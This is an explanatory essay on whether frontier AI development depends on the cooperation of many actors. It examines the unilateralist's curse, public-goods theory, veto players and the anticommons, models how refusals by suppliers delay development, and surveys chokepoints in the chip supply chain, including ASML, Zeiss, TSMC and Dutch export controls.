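# Whether frontier AI development depends on the cooperation of many actors

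## The claim that AI can be advanced alone but restrained only together

Frontier AI development means training the most capable general-purpose AI models and building the computing capacity this takes. A few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their models are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run the network on text and other data, measure how far each output is from its target, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this so many times that it occupies thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, for weeks or months. The chips perform huge numbers of multiplications in parallel and must constantly pass results to one another, so companies pack them into data centers, which provide power, cooling and fast connections.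 The resulting computing capacity is called "compute".

Some researchers think that AI systems may soon be able to kill people on a vast scale or escape human control, and want to slow or halt frontier development. A common objection, the asymmetry claim, is that one actor can advance AI alone, while restraint needs the agreement of many. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), quoted the everyday American version, "If we don't do it, then China will," in order to reject it in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, available at openparliament.ca.

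A stronger version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who himself wants development to stop. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace 2022) quotes it while arguing for the other side. Yudkowsky wrote that if two leading laboratories, DeepMind and Anthropic, understood the danger and withdrew, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He reasoned that chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors can reach any given capability. He estimated that two years after the first developer can build something catastrophic, five others will be able to. On this argument, restraint by the leaders only delays the catastrophe unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide.

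Even people who deny that AI progress is inevitable tend to accept part of this claim. *What if we just didn't build AGI?*, an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work), accepts that nobody wants to urge caution while others push ahead.

### Two ideas behind the claim

The first idea is the unilateralist's curse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The global temperature falls by almost one degree. Each nation honestly estimates what would be good for everyone, but the most optimistic estimate determines what happens to all twenty.

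In their model, each agent's estimate of an initiative's value equals the true value plus a random error. If each agent has probability p of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the probability that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a single agent errs about 16 percent of the time. The chance of a mistaken launch rises to about 50 percent with four agents and about 97 percent with twenty.

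The formula assumes that errors are independent. AI developers read much the same research and hire from the same pool of people, which should make their errors more alike and the curse weaker than the formula suggests. The model also leaves out profit, which makes the curse stronger. It is also disputed whether the curse does much harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue against them.

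They also describe the opposite problem, which matters more here. Sometimes any one member of a group can block an initiative, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. The member with the most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome, and too few initiatives go ahead. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. So the curse supports the asymmetry claim only if AI developers resemble the twenty nations more than the sponsors of a resolution.

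The second idea is older and comes from the economics of public goods, or benefits that everyone shares. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that individual efforts can combine in different ways. Under a best-shot rule, the community's benefit depends on the largest single contribution. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, from the magazine *Resources*, gives the example of an asteroid on course for Earth. One successful deflection would save everyone, and one country could pay for it alone. Under a weakest-link rule, the benefit depends on the smallest contribution. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along his own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone.

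Applied to AI, the two rules describe the same fact. The frontier is the capability of the best model anyone has built, so it is a maximum over developers. If restraint means staying below some level of capability, the world is only as restrained as its least restrained developer, so restraint is a minimum over developers.

Restraint is not necessarily hopeless. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under ordinary conditions, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this prediction on people in a laboratory and reported strong confirmation. An islander who skimps on his dyke floods himself, so he cannot live off his neighbors' work. Unlike that islander, however, a developer who presses on alone may expect to gain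 something by it.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous developers believe AI to be, which Grace shows with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 10, and if the world survives, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player. If the other player builds, building is better, with an expected result of −6 compared with −10 for abstaining. If the other player abstains, abstaining is better, with a result of 0 compared with −1 for building. Each player wants to do what the other does, so mutual restraint can hold once it is in place. If the chance of catastrophe is very low, the game becomes an ordinary arms race again, and if it is very high, neither player wants to build at all. Grace says she made up the numbers. She argues that calling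 AI development a race assumes particular payoffs, and that people who do so seldom check that assumption.

### The reply: nobody builds frontier AI alone

The argument so far treats each developer as a single decision-maker who needs nobody's permission. Much of Grace's essay gives reasons to doubt that restraint requires everyone to act together, and some of these reasons also cast doubt on the idea that a developer can advance AI alone. She writes that people who dismiss slowing AI tend to imagine either terrorism or an implausible global agreement. She lists more ordinary options: persuading researchers, funders and hardware manufacturers to stop advancing AI, paying or shaming those who remain unconvinced, moving investment to other research, and reducing the supply of chips through regulation or sellers' own choices. Many of these people could act without waiting for the rest of the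 world. She adds that countries have converged on caution about human cloning and genetic manipulation without explicit coordination, although the technology might have made them more competitive.

Grace's historical cases show that valuable technologies do stall. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed some 500,000 people a year worldwide. But strep vaccines drew far less money and rivalry between states than AI does, so the case shows that restraint is possible but gives little indication of what restraining AI would take. Grace guesses that persuading the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would bring a decent slowdown, but admits she has little evidence for this. Grace (2026) presses the point harder in *An easy coordination problem?*, asking why Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei,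 who all run AI companies and warn of the danger, could not agree on a pause and then win over the "other necessary people", including the leader of China.

Grace does not say so, but her list implies that no frontier developer is self-sufficient and that development is itself a joint activity. If researchers, funders and hardware makers could slow AI by withdrawing, a developer who wants to press ahead needs them to stay.

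*AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that advancing AI also depends on many actors. It criticizes *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a leading laboratory uses AI to speed up its own research and only the US executive branch is in a position to stop it. The essay objects that the laboratory in the scenario never makes a profit, so it would have to keep raising capital. It would also have to rent computing capacity or find partners to build it, and its investors, suppliers and partners could all influence what it develops. The essay notes that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he could not have prevailed without Microsoft's support. The episode is decent evidence that an outside partner can decide who runs a laboratory, but weaker evidence that partners restrain development, since Microsoft used its influence to keep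 the company going. The essay limits its claim to the period before superintelligence, after which it expects such dependencies to break down.

Krueger makes the same observation to argue for a more drastic measure. In *AI is not inevitable*, which announces his campaign group Evitable, he writes that scaling up AI relies on concentrated supply chains, unprecedented investment and government support, and he proposes that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In a later post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, he concedes that the plan becomes less effective each year, because chips accumulate and the knowledge of how to make them spreads. He and Yudkowsky agree on this point. The dependence on suppliers applies to frontier development, and a smaller actor may later need fewer suppliers to do what only frontier developers can do today.

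The asymmetry claim itself helps to produce government support for AI developers. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, companies first used talk of a US-China race to argue against regulation, and that talk then brought them investment, subsidies and export controls that favor the dominant firms. A government that believes someone else will build AI anyway has a reason to help its own developers, and its help makes that prediction more likely to come true.

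Hirshleifer's terms can express the reply quite precisely. Each developer's capability is close to a weakest-link outcome across its own inputs, since chips can't train a model without electricity, and even with both a developer needs engineers. The frontier is set by the developer whose weakest input is strongest. If a supplier turns away one developer, that developer falls behind and another leads, but the frontier itself stops moving if a supplier on whom every developer relies turns them all away. This is a simplification, since better algorithms can make up for some missing chips. Brooks's objection to the island story also applies. An islander worried about his neighbor's low dyke can wall in his own half of the island completely by making his dyke half as long again. Developers can similarly provide some inputs for themselves. Van de Graaf (2025), in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race*,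 reports that when Ireland's grid operator froze new data center projects in 2022, it exempted those that could generate their own power.

Defenders of the asymmetry claim can answer that suppliers cooperate because the developer pays them, and do not have to be persuaded that AI is a good idea. Restraint has to be negotiated, and the policy institute Chatham House has judged enforceable agreements on AI politically untenable for both the United States and China.

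### One model, from financing to training

Suppose OpenAI wants to train its next model in data centers built for the purpose under its Stargate program. It first needs money, long before the model can earn any. Building its own data centers frees OpenAI from some of Microsoft's leverage, but as *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* observes, OpenAI takes on new partners in exchange: the Japanese group SoftBank as a large investor, Oracle for servers, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for chips that OpenAI designs. Nvidia designs most other AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of those too.

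While the chips are on order, someone has to find a site with enough land and water, obtain local permits and secure a grid connection, an agreement by a utility or grid operator to supply a stated amount of power. Contractors then put up the building and install the machines. Researchers can start the training run only after all this is done, and they have to monitor it, fix failures and test the resulting model. If customers buy the model, their payments help fund the next one.

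*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, September 2026) puts the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' combined planned capital spending for the year at $725 billion, though that total covers more than AI.

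| Input | Who supplies it | When the developer needs it | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors, lenders, and hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centers) | First, and again for each expansion | About $725 billion of capital spending by four hyperscalers in 2026 (Tom's Hardware) |
| AI chips | Nvidia and other designers; TSMC as manufacturer | On order well before training, in place when it starts | Thousands for one state-of-the-art model (Van de Graaf) |
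| Minerals for chips and buildings | Mines and refiners | Before manufacture and construction | China refines 80 to 90 percent of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths (Van de Graaf) |
| Servers and data centers | Oracle, hyperscalers, builders | Before training, then throughout | More than 40 percent of the world's data centers are in the United States (Van de Graaf) |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Connection before opening, power throughout | 946 megawatts at the largest operating site (Epoch AI); 5,000 at a campus planned in Abu Dhabi (Van de Graaf) |
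| Land, water and permits | Landowners, water suppliers, local authorities | Before construction; water throughout | Millions of gallons of water a day for cooling (Van de Graaf) |
| Skilled work | Researchers and engineers | Throughout | – |
| Legal permission and state support | Host governments | Throughout | €20 billion for the European Commission's InvestAI program (AI Now Institute) |

Developers must obtain several of these inputs a year or more before training begins. If a chipmaker stops selling today, it hardly affects the model now in training, because the chips are already installed. It mostly affects models still being planned. Withdrawing staff or electricity has a faster effect, since a training run stops without them. Any of these refusals would amount to a veto only if the developer couldn't get the same thing elsewhere in time.

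## When a dependency amounts to a veto

*Veto Players* (Tsebelis, 2002) defines a veto player as a person or institution whose agreement is needed to change a policy. The US constitution makes the president, the House and the Senate veto players over legislation, but no constitution lists who has to agree to a training run. A town council can refuse a permit for a building, for example, but the developer may build in the next county. Whether a supplier or an official holds a veto over AI development therefore depends on the circumstances, and five questions help to settle it.

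1. Does the developer need the input? It needs electricity, for example, but it may not need the local utility if it can generate its own.
2. Is there a substitute, and would it arrive in time? Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, puts the time to build a gigawatt-scale data center at about two years. A developer that loses a site it expected to use in six months can't replace it by building another, though it may be able to rent machines.
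3. Does the holder have the legal authority to refuse? A supplier under contract may have to deliver or pay damages. Sometimes the authority belongs to somebody else: one Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, but the Dutch government decides where it may export them.
4. Can the holder bear the cost? It loses the sale at the very least, and the developer or a friendly government may retaliate.
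5. Can anyone override the refusal? A court may strike it down, or a state may take the decision away from a town.

For a veto, the answers have to be yes, no, yes, yes and no. Any other combination leaves the holder with leverage at most.

Money complicates the comparison with politics. Tsebelis leaves aside actors who accept a change they dislike in return for some payoff, because such deals make almost any outcome possible and prevent systematic analysis. But developers normally pay their suppliers. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, writes that all theories of this kind share the simple idea that actors with veto power use it against whatever goes against their interests. A chipmaker that earns most of its profit from AI may have the power to stop a developer but no reason to use it.

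A refusal to cooperate may stop AI development, delay it, or make it more expensive, and it may affect one developer or all of them, which gives six cases.

| Effect | On one developer | On the whole frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Stops it | Lenders call in their loans and the company closes | The only manufacturer of advanced AI chips stops making them for anyone |
| Delays it | A utility connects a new site two years late | A government with no equivalent elsewhere freezes new data centers for two years |
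| Raises the price | A town demands a new water plant in return for a permit | Chips become scarce and every developer pays more |

Delaying the leading developer may hardly delay the frontier. If the leader loses nine months and its nearest rival is three months behind, the rival reaches the next level of capability three months later than the leader would have. The frontier's delay is the leader's own delay or its lead over that rival, whichever is shorter.

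Rivals can also supply what a developer lacks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, a price that Epoch AI suspects includes a large premium. Epoch AI also estimates that the five developers with the most computing capacity together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. A developer refused by its cloud provider can therefore try to outbid other customers for capacity elsewhere, although the market was already tight by May 2026 and the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30 percent that year.

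### The chance that everyone refuses

A small model shows why the number of suppliers usually matters more than their hostility. Suppose a developer needs several inputs. Input i has mᵢ suppliers, and each refuses with probability qᵢ, independently of the others. The developer goes without the input only if all of them refuse, which happens with probability qᵢ^mᵢ. It can go ahead only if it gets every input, so the probability that development stops is

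1 − ∏(1 − qᵢ^mᵢ),

where ∏ means multiplying the brackets together for all the inputs. The first two of the five questions determine which inputs belong in the formula and how many suppliers each one has. The other three bear on q, which should be the probability that a supplier refuses and that the refusal stands.

Hirshleifer's best-shot rule applies among the suppliers of any one input, since one willing supplier is enough. If every input has only one supplier and all suppliers are equally likely to refuse, the formula becomes the one Bostrom and colleagues use for the unilateralist's curse, with refusing to supply in place of launching an initiative.

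Suppose a developer needs one site and one chip manufacturer. Forty towns have suitable land, and each independently refuses with probability 0.9, so the chance that all forty refuse is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. The only manufacturer has a 5 percent chance of refusing, which makes it more than three times as likely to stop the project as the forty towns together. The total risk that the project is stopped is about 6.4 percent. A second manufacturer, equally likely to refuse and independent of the first, would reduce the chance of going without chips from 5 percent to 0.25 percent.

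Having many possible sites protects a developer less when a higher authority can ban them all. If the forty towns are in one state whose legislature bans data centers with probability 0.1, the chance that the developer finds no site in the state rises from 1.5 percent to about 11 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.015). The legislature is far less likely to refuse than any one town, but its ban applies to all forty. The developer could still build in another state, but a national ban would leave only sites abroad.

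Towns' decisions can also be correlated without a ban. Suppose public opinion is hostile half the time, when each town refuses with probability 0.99, and milder the other half, when each refuses with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all forty refuse rises from 1.5 percent to about 33 percent, nearly all of it from the hostile periods. Some real towns have turned data centers away, and towns hear about one another's disputes, so assuming independence probably understates the risk to developers.

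Correlation between different inputs, by contrast, lowers the chance of losing at least one of them. If an investor and a cloud provider each refuse 5 percent of the time, independently, the developer loses at least one of them 9.75 percent of the time. If one company fills both roles, as Microsoft did for OpenAI, and would withdraw both together, the figure is 5 percent. Tsebelis warns of a similar mistake in counting veto players. Under his absorption rule, a veto player whose preferences lie among those of the others adds no further constraint. An exporter that refuses only the customers its government has already barred is nominally a separate dependency, but it adds nothing to the government's refusal.

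The example also overstates the chances of developers that need more than one site, because the formula counts a single agreement as success. With the same forty towns deciding independently, only four agree on average, and a developer that needs five sites fails to get them about 63 percent of the time. The formula also doesn't account for delay. If a developer that needs only one site approaches the towns one after another and each takes six months to decide, it will need ten attempts on average, or five years, when there are plenty of towns to try. Developers can shorten this by applying in several places at once.

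The value of q also changes as people bargain. A developer that has lost thirty applications can offer the next town more money, which makes a thirty-first refusal less likely. The remaining towns may notice the earlier refusals and ask for more. For these reasons, the formula is better for comparing dependencies than for forecasting whether anyone will stop a project.

### When each of many holders can block

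If a project could go in any of forty towns, each town has less power to block it because the others are alternatives. But when a power line crosses land belonging to forty owners, the utility needs land from every one of them, so each additional owner makes a refusal more likely. Even with only twenty owners, if each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64 percent.

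The legal scholar Michael Heller named this problem the "tragedy of the anticommons". An anticommons is a resource that goes underused because many people can each exclude the rest, whereas a commons, such as an open pasture, is overused because nobody can keep the others out. Heller was writing largely about Russia's disappointing move from socialist to market institutions. He remarked that the problem lacked a formal economic model, and Buchanan and Yoon (2000) supplied one in *Symmetric Tragedies*.

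An anticommons can hold back a project even if none of the owners opposes it. Suppose that the share of a resource that people use is 1 − P, where P is the total price they pay for access. A single owner earns P(1 − P), so it charges ½ and half of the resource is used. If two owners can each exclude users and set their prices separately, each does best by charging ⅓ when the other does too. The total price is then ⅔, and use falls to a third. With nine owners, use falls to a tenth. The owners also earn less in total than the single owner did, because each ignores the customers the others lose when it raises its price. *Fragmentation in Property* reaches the same result in a more general model, where underuse grows with the number of fragments and with how much more valuable the fragments are together than apart.

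Data centers fit that description well, since land is of little use to a developer without power, water and a permit in the same place. Whether this gives the local holders a veto depends on how many other sites the developer could use. Suppose a site needs four independent approvals, each with a 30 percent chance of refusal. The site then fails 76 percent of the time. If the developer has ten such sites, and the outcome at each is independent of the others, all ten fail only about 6 percent of the time. The anticommons is therefore much more likely to block a particular site than to stop a developer who can build elsewhere.

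Many vetoes do not always favor caution, either. Tsebelis's central claim is that many veto players with very different preferences make the status quo hard to change, whatever it is. Each additional approval is another chance to stop a developer that needs permission to build. But if the law already allows the developer to train a model, people who want to restrain it need new legislation, which the House, the Senate and the president can each obstruct.

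### How long a refusal delays development

Suppose a developer's computing capacity is C and grows by a factor g each year, so that after t years it is C·gᵗ. A refusal then takes away a fraction f, which leaves (1 − f)·C. The developer is back where it was when (1 − f)·gᵗ = 1. Taking logarithms gives the delay in years:

t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln g.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated g from public records of about 500 systems. They fitted a trend to the systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they opened, and found that performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. With g = 2.5, a developer that loses a fifth of its capacity reaches each later level of capacity ln(1.25)/ln(2.5) = 0.24 years late, or about 2.9 months. Losing half delays it by only nine months.

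| Share of capacity lost | Growth of 1.5× a year | Growth of 2.5× a year | Growth of 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 6.6 months | 2.9 months | 1.7 months |
| 50 percent | 20.5 months | 9.1 months | 5.2 months |
| 90 percent | 68 months | 30 months | 17 months |

The right value of g is uncertain. Pilz and colleagues give a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7, which barely changes the 2.9-month delay, but their data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Other measures grow faster. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would reduce the delay to 2.3 months. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, the rate used in the last column.

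These figures assume that growth continues as before. This assumption would be roughly right if a landlord shut one of a developer's data centers while its orders for new chips and buildings went ahead. Most refusals, such as a chipmaker's halt to sales or a utility's freeze on new connections, cut future growth instead. If the annual growth factor falls from g to h, then after t years the developer is t·(1 − ln h/ln g) years behind its old path, and the delay keeps growing.

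In Pilz and colleagues' figures, the performance of leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, because they used 1.6 times as many chips each year and each chip performed 1.6 times as well. A developer that could not add chips, but could replace them with newer ones, would still grow by a factor of 1.6 a year and fall nearly six months further behind every year. If it could get no additional electricity, its growth would depend on performance per watt, which improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. It would then lose about eight months every year and be about two years behind after three years. Unless the developer finds a way around it, a lasting limit on growth sets it back far more than suddenly losing a fifth of its machines.

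Growth may also slow for reasons unrelated to refusals. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Its analysis of developers' share of world capacity suggests a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry as a whole, partly by taking a larger share of that capacity. If they started with 20 percent and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's tripled, they would be using about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only about as fast as chip production.

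At that point a refusal would do more damage, because lost capacity takes longer to recover when growth is slower, as the table shows, and the developer would find less capacity to rent from others. Krueger concedes that controls on chips become less effective each year, which may be true of small developers but wrong, for a time, about the largest.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to estimate how much slower growth in computing capacity would slow growth in AI ability. They measured ability by the "time horizon", a metric from the research organization METR. It is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Less compute slows progress in two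 ways, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill et al. infer that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

In an analysis based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years instead of four, because more of the remaining progress must happen after spending growth slows.

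The evidence for proportionality is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly straight line between the logarithms of compute and time horizon, with some flattening at the top. They do not consider this result decisive. They also assume that algorithmic progress is limited by compute, not labor, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software without needing more chips. If that happened, withholding chips would delay AI progress much less.

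More recent measurements also cast doubt on Whitfill and colleagues' model. It started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR has since cut its values for recent AI models by up to 20 percent, too little to account for the difference. New computing capacity did not accelerate similarly, so progress in AI capabilities seems able to speed up without a matching rise in compute. A chip shortage may therefore slow progress by less than the model implies.

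## Chips and the machines that make them

Chip production depends on a chain of several suppliers without rivals, each of which can stop development on its own. TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips, uses machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the most advanced of these machines contain mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make.

### From mirrors to finished chips

Chipmakers build circuits in layers on a thin disk of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, chemicals wash away the parts the light softened, and an etching tool cuts the pattern into the surface underneath. Finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* describes the two main types of lithography machine that ASML sells. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use light of 193 nanometers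 and can make chips down to the generation known as 7 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometers and make the newer generations, including the best AI chips.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine guides it through a vacuum with mirrors made of hundreds of thin layers. A laser produces the light by heating droplets of tin to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds this light source with lasers from the German company Trumpf. ASML produces about 70 EUV machines a year and has no competitor. Canon has spent years trying to stamp circuits onto wafers instead, but the stamps wear out. ASML and Zeiss began their joint EUV project in 1998, and chipmakers started mass production with the machines about twenty years later. A newcomer could learn from their work, but would probably still need many years.

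TSMC has few rivals. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, but neither has the spare capacity to replace TSMC, and a designer would have to rework its chips to switch to either. New factories take years to reach volume production, and TSMC's first Arizona plant, announced in May 2020, took more than four. That plant protects customers against disrupted production in Taiwan, but TSMC could still refuse to supply them.

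An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all of this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and processor into one component, and TSMC also does most of this packaging.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares these stages using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV machines score 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100, high-bandwidth memory 4,174 and cloud computing 1,410. The shares in the table come from Akimitsu, except the one for mirrors, which comes from Dylan.

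| Stage | Leading share | Substitutes | What replacing the leader would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss, 100 percent | None | A new optics industry |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100 percent | DUV machines, at higher cost and lower yield | Probably many years of development |
| Leading-edge manufacture | Taiwan, 92 percent | Samsung, Intel | Reworked designs and new factories, over four years in TSMC's own case |
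| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57 percent | The other two | More than doubling the others' output |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90 percent | Smaller packaging firms | New production lines |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, about 86 percent | Google, Amazon, AMD and others | Roughly two years for a new design, plus room at TSMC |

Akimitsu presents the figure for Taiwan as current but cites a 2021 source, so it may be out of date. The index measures market concentration, which is slightly different from whether a single supplier has a veto. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score, which is 2.4 for high-bandwidth memory. But if the largest of the three actual suppliers refused to sell, its customers would need spare capacity at the other two, and in a shortage there may be none.

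Design is the easiest stage to replace, at least for the largest developers. Google designs its own AI chips and rents them to others, so some developers would have an alternative if Nvidia refused to sell to them. Nvidia and Google would both be affected if TSMC refused to make their chips.

Chipmaking has more chokepoints than are usually listed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites OECD findings that making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals. In *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin used industry data from about 2021 to show that two Japanese companies, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 percent of the machines that coat wafers for advanced lithography, and that American companies made 96 percent of chip-design software. Lin adds that a high market share can be misleading, because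 some of the tools whose production is concentrated are fairly simple and other countries could learn to make them.

### The case for compute as a point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard argument for controlling AI through its hardware. It contrasts compute with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can easily copy and share, and attributes four properties to compute. Compute is detectable, because a large training run uses thousands of chips and a great deal of power. It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. It is quantifiable, because anyone with access can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. The paper concludes that policymakers can use compute to see who is developing AI, influence who gets to develop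 it, and enforce rules.

Excludability and concentration matter most to a supplier that wants to refuse a customer. Excludability means that withholding chips deprives the customer of them, and concentration means that only a few companies need to agree to refuse. The other two properties help a supplier or government find out whether the customer has obtained chips elsewhere.

Later work mostly supports the claim about concentration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, judged American chip export controls "mostly successful", although some buyers evade them through third countries.

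Critics have focused on rules that apply above a fixed amount of training compute. The survey reports Hooker's argument that such thresholds will probably fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A developer can also train a large model, keep it private, and use its outputs to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that thresholds are useful as a first screen but not enough alone, partly because a finished model can become more capable by using more compute on each answer. These problems are serious for regulators, but a company can stop selling chips without relying on a threshold.

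Mueller's broader objection, also in the survey, is that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over computing in general. In support, the survey notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on machines scattered across continents. At two bytes per parameter, such a model takes up about 20 gigabytes, compared with about 1 terabyte for the top open models. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that distributed training still needs a lot of compute in total. Spreading a training run over many places therefore reduces a developer's dependence on a town or landlord much more than its dependence on a chipmaker.

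### Whether Europe could hold AI development hostage

The blog post *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* argues that the European Union could ban exports of EUV machines and Zeiss optics, and that chip production would eventually stop everywhere. Chip production does depend on this equipment, which has no substitute, but the legal authority to block exports lies with member states, which still set and enforce their own export controls, as CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explains. The Netherlands could stop ASML from exporting. It is less clear whether Germany could stop Zeiss, because Zeiss delivers its mirrors to a customer inside the EU, where goods generally move freely.

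A general export ban would stop nearly all of ASML's sales of the banned machines. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, reports that less than 1 percent of the company's revenue of over €32 billion in 2025 came from Europe. The US could also retaliate. Casteels stresses the foreign direct product rule, which lets the US control goods made abroad using American technology or software.

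However, that rule gives Washington limited power to counter a Dutch refusal, because it lets Washington forbid ASML to ship a machine but not compel it to ship one. If Washington retaliated by withholding Cymer's light sources, ASML could not build EUV machines at all, which would make the European ban complete. Washington would have to hurt the Netherlands in some other way until it gave in.

Dylan, a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, examined how much leverage ASML gives the Dutch in practice. The preview of his forthcoming paper draws on interviews with senior former US and Dutch officials who took part in talks about DUV machines between 2022 and 2024. The themes in their answers included whether the Dutch would have acted without American pressure and why the US did not use its strongest legal power sooner. He chose ASML because it is as strong a chokepoint as a medium-sized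 country is likely to have. If even ASML gave the Dutch little leverage, other countries could expect less from their own chokepoints.

The Netherlands blocked exports of ASML's EUV machines to China in 2019 under American pressure, before ASML had delivered any there, according to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and presses its allies to follow |
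| January 2023 | President Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Rutte, and the two governments later reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licenses for ASML's most advanced DUV models |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands grants licenses that let ASML ship to China until January 2024 |
| October 2023 | The US claims control over some less advanced ASML models bound for advanced chip production, however little American content they have |
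| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licenses for two of the advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands brings the less advanced models under its own controls, and the American claim over them lapses |
| December 2024 | The US uses the foreign direct product rule to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

The Dutch appear to have had some leverage. US officials described the October 2022 controls, which hurt American equipment makers, partly as a "down payment" to win over allies. ASML also gained time, and China's share of its sales of DUV immersion machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 45 percent in 2023. Even the American claim of October 2023 helped the Dutch, because they could tell Beijing that Washington had forced them.

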